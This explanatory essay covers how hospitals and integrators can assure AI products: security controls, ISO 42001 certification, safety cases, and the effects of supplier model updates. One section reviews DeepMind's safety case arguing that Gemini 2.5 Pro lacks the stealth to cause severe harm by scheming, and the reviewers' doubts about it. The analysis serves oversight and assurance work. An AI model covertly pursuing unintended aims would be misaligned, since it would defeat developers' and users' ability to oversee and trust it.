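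The last row of the table matters most to patients. NIST's controls protect information from people who shouldn't read it, change it or make it unavailable. Security engineers call protection against improper changes "integrity", which is largely unrelated to a car's safety integrity levels. If a model ranks a heart attack last and the ranking reaches the clinician unchanged, the ranking has perfect integrity in the security sense.

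One control in the catalogue calls for checking that a program's output matches the expected content, but its purpose is to catch signs of an attack, and NIST's standard baselines don't include it. In 2025 NIST began drafting sets of controls specifically for AI systems. These may do more to protect weights and training data, but they are still about security, so the hospital would have to get its evidence about accuracy somewhere else.

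### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does these things. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between, and states which parts of the organisation and which activities it covers.

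The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or safe. The standard mostly leaves it to the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. One certified integrator might refuse to sell a product that ranks more than 20 in 10,000 referrals too low, while another might accept up to 200. Both could pass their audits if they assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed their own procedures. A company can also release and retire several models during the life of one certificate. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, well over a year before it released Claude Fable 5.

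Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, a company may not put the mark for a certified management system on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. A vendor that calls its software "an ISO 42001-certified model" is making the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

A certificate of this kind is still useful evidence, since a certified integrator is more likely to have measured its error rate and to have someone who deals with complaints. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that test results alone can't justify deploying AI that could cause severe harm, and that aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about the organisation as well. The hospital could ask the integrator for both its certificate and the impact assessment of the referral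 product, since only the assessment is about the product.

### What a safety case covers

Whoever writes a safety case has to say what is safe, in what setting and why. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a common format made up of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the referral product, the claim might be that no more than 20 in 10,000 urgent patients at this hospital wait too long because of a bad ranking. The evidence might be a trial at another hospital, and the argument would have to explain why patients there are similar enough.

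In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. A scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini fell short. Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the case.

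These reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" included the memory, tools and guardrails, which matters because the case is about what the model is *unable* to do. A bare model might fail a test of stealth but pass it with a memory that lets it keep notes between sessions. If DeepMind had tested the model with guardrails, the results might not hold for a copy without them. The setting was also unclear, because the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise.

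The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital is a poor example, because its loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is a much better one. Its update did so much damage because the system around the code sent it straight to millions of computers with privileged access.

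The reviewers used the car industry's ratings to decide how strong the evidence should be. They judged the possible harm severe, the exposure potentially high and the controllability uncertain, so the case needed to be rigorous. They separately judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in use.

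The reviewers worked mostly from published documents, and DeepMind may have an unpublished description of the system. They praised the company for setting out its argument openly and said the gaps reflect the state of the field. But a company wanting to use Gemini in its own product couldn't tell from this case which parts of DeepMind's system it would have to copy for the argument to apply.

### When the supplier changes the model

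The reviewers also wanted the case to state how long it remains valid, because the argument relies on the absence of certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is working to improve. The problem is worse for an integrator that rents its model. *A Structured Approach* points out that developers freeze aircraft software after certification. The supplier of a rented model, however, may keep updating it, and the evidence then describes an earlier version of the system.

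An update that improves the model can make the product worse. Suppose the old version made 200 errors in 10,000 referrals, and the filter and the clinician stopped all but 20. The new version makes only 150, and the supplier truthfully advertises the improvement. But the remaining errors are subtler, and the filter and the clinician stop only 110 of them, so 40 reach patients, double the previous rate.

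The hospital might not notice for months. If it handles 50 referrals a day, it can expect about three errors to get through in a 30-day month with the old version and six with the new one. Even with the old version, about one month in twelve would have six or more by chance. *A Structured Approach* recommends linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements and renewing the evidence whenever the system changes. Live measurements alone would be slow to detect a rise in rare errors. The hospital could find out sooner by running each new version on the referrals from the original trial, with the filter and a clinician in place, before any patient depends on it.

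The integrator needs to know when the model has a new version. An aircraft integrator has to record the exact version of every reusable component. An integrator with a copy of the weights could do the same by checking that the file hasn't changed. But one that rents the model over the internet never sees the file and has to trust the version name the supplier gives it. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, though they eventually retire them.

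Regulators can approve some changes in advance. The FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a plan that describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker can carry them out without a new application. This suits an integrator that plans to retrain its own model every year. It doesn't help with a change that the supplier hasn't announced, so the integrator also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version running until the new tests are finished.
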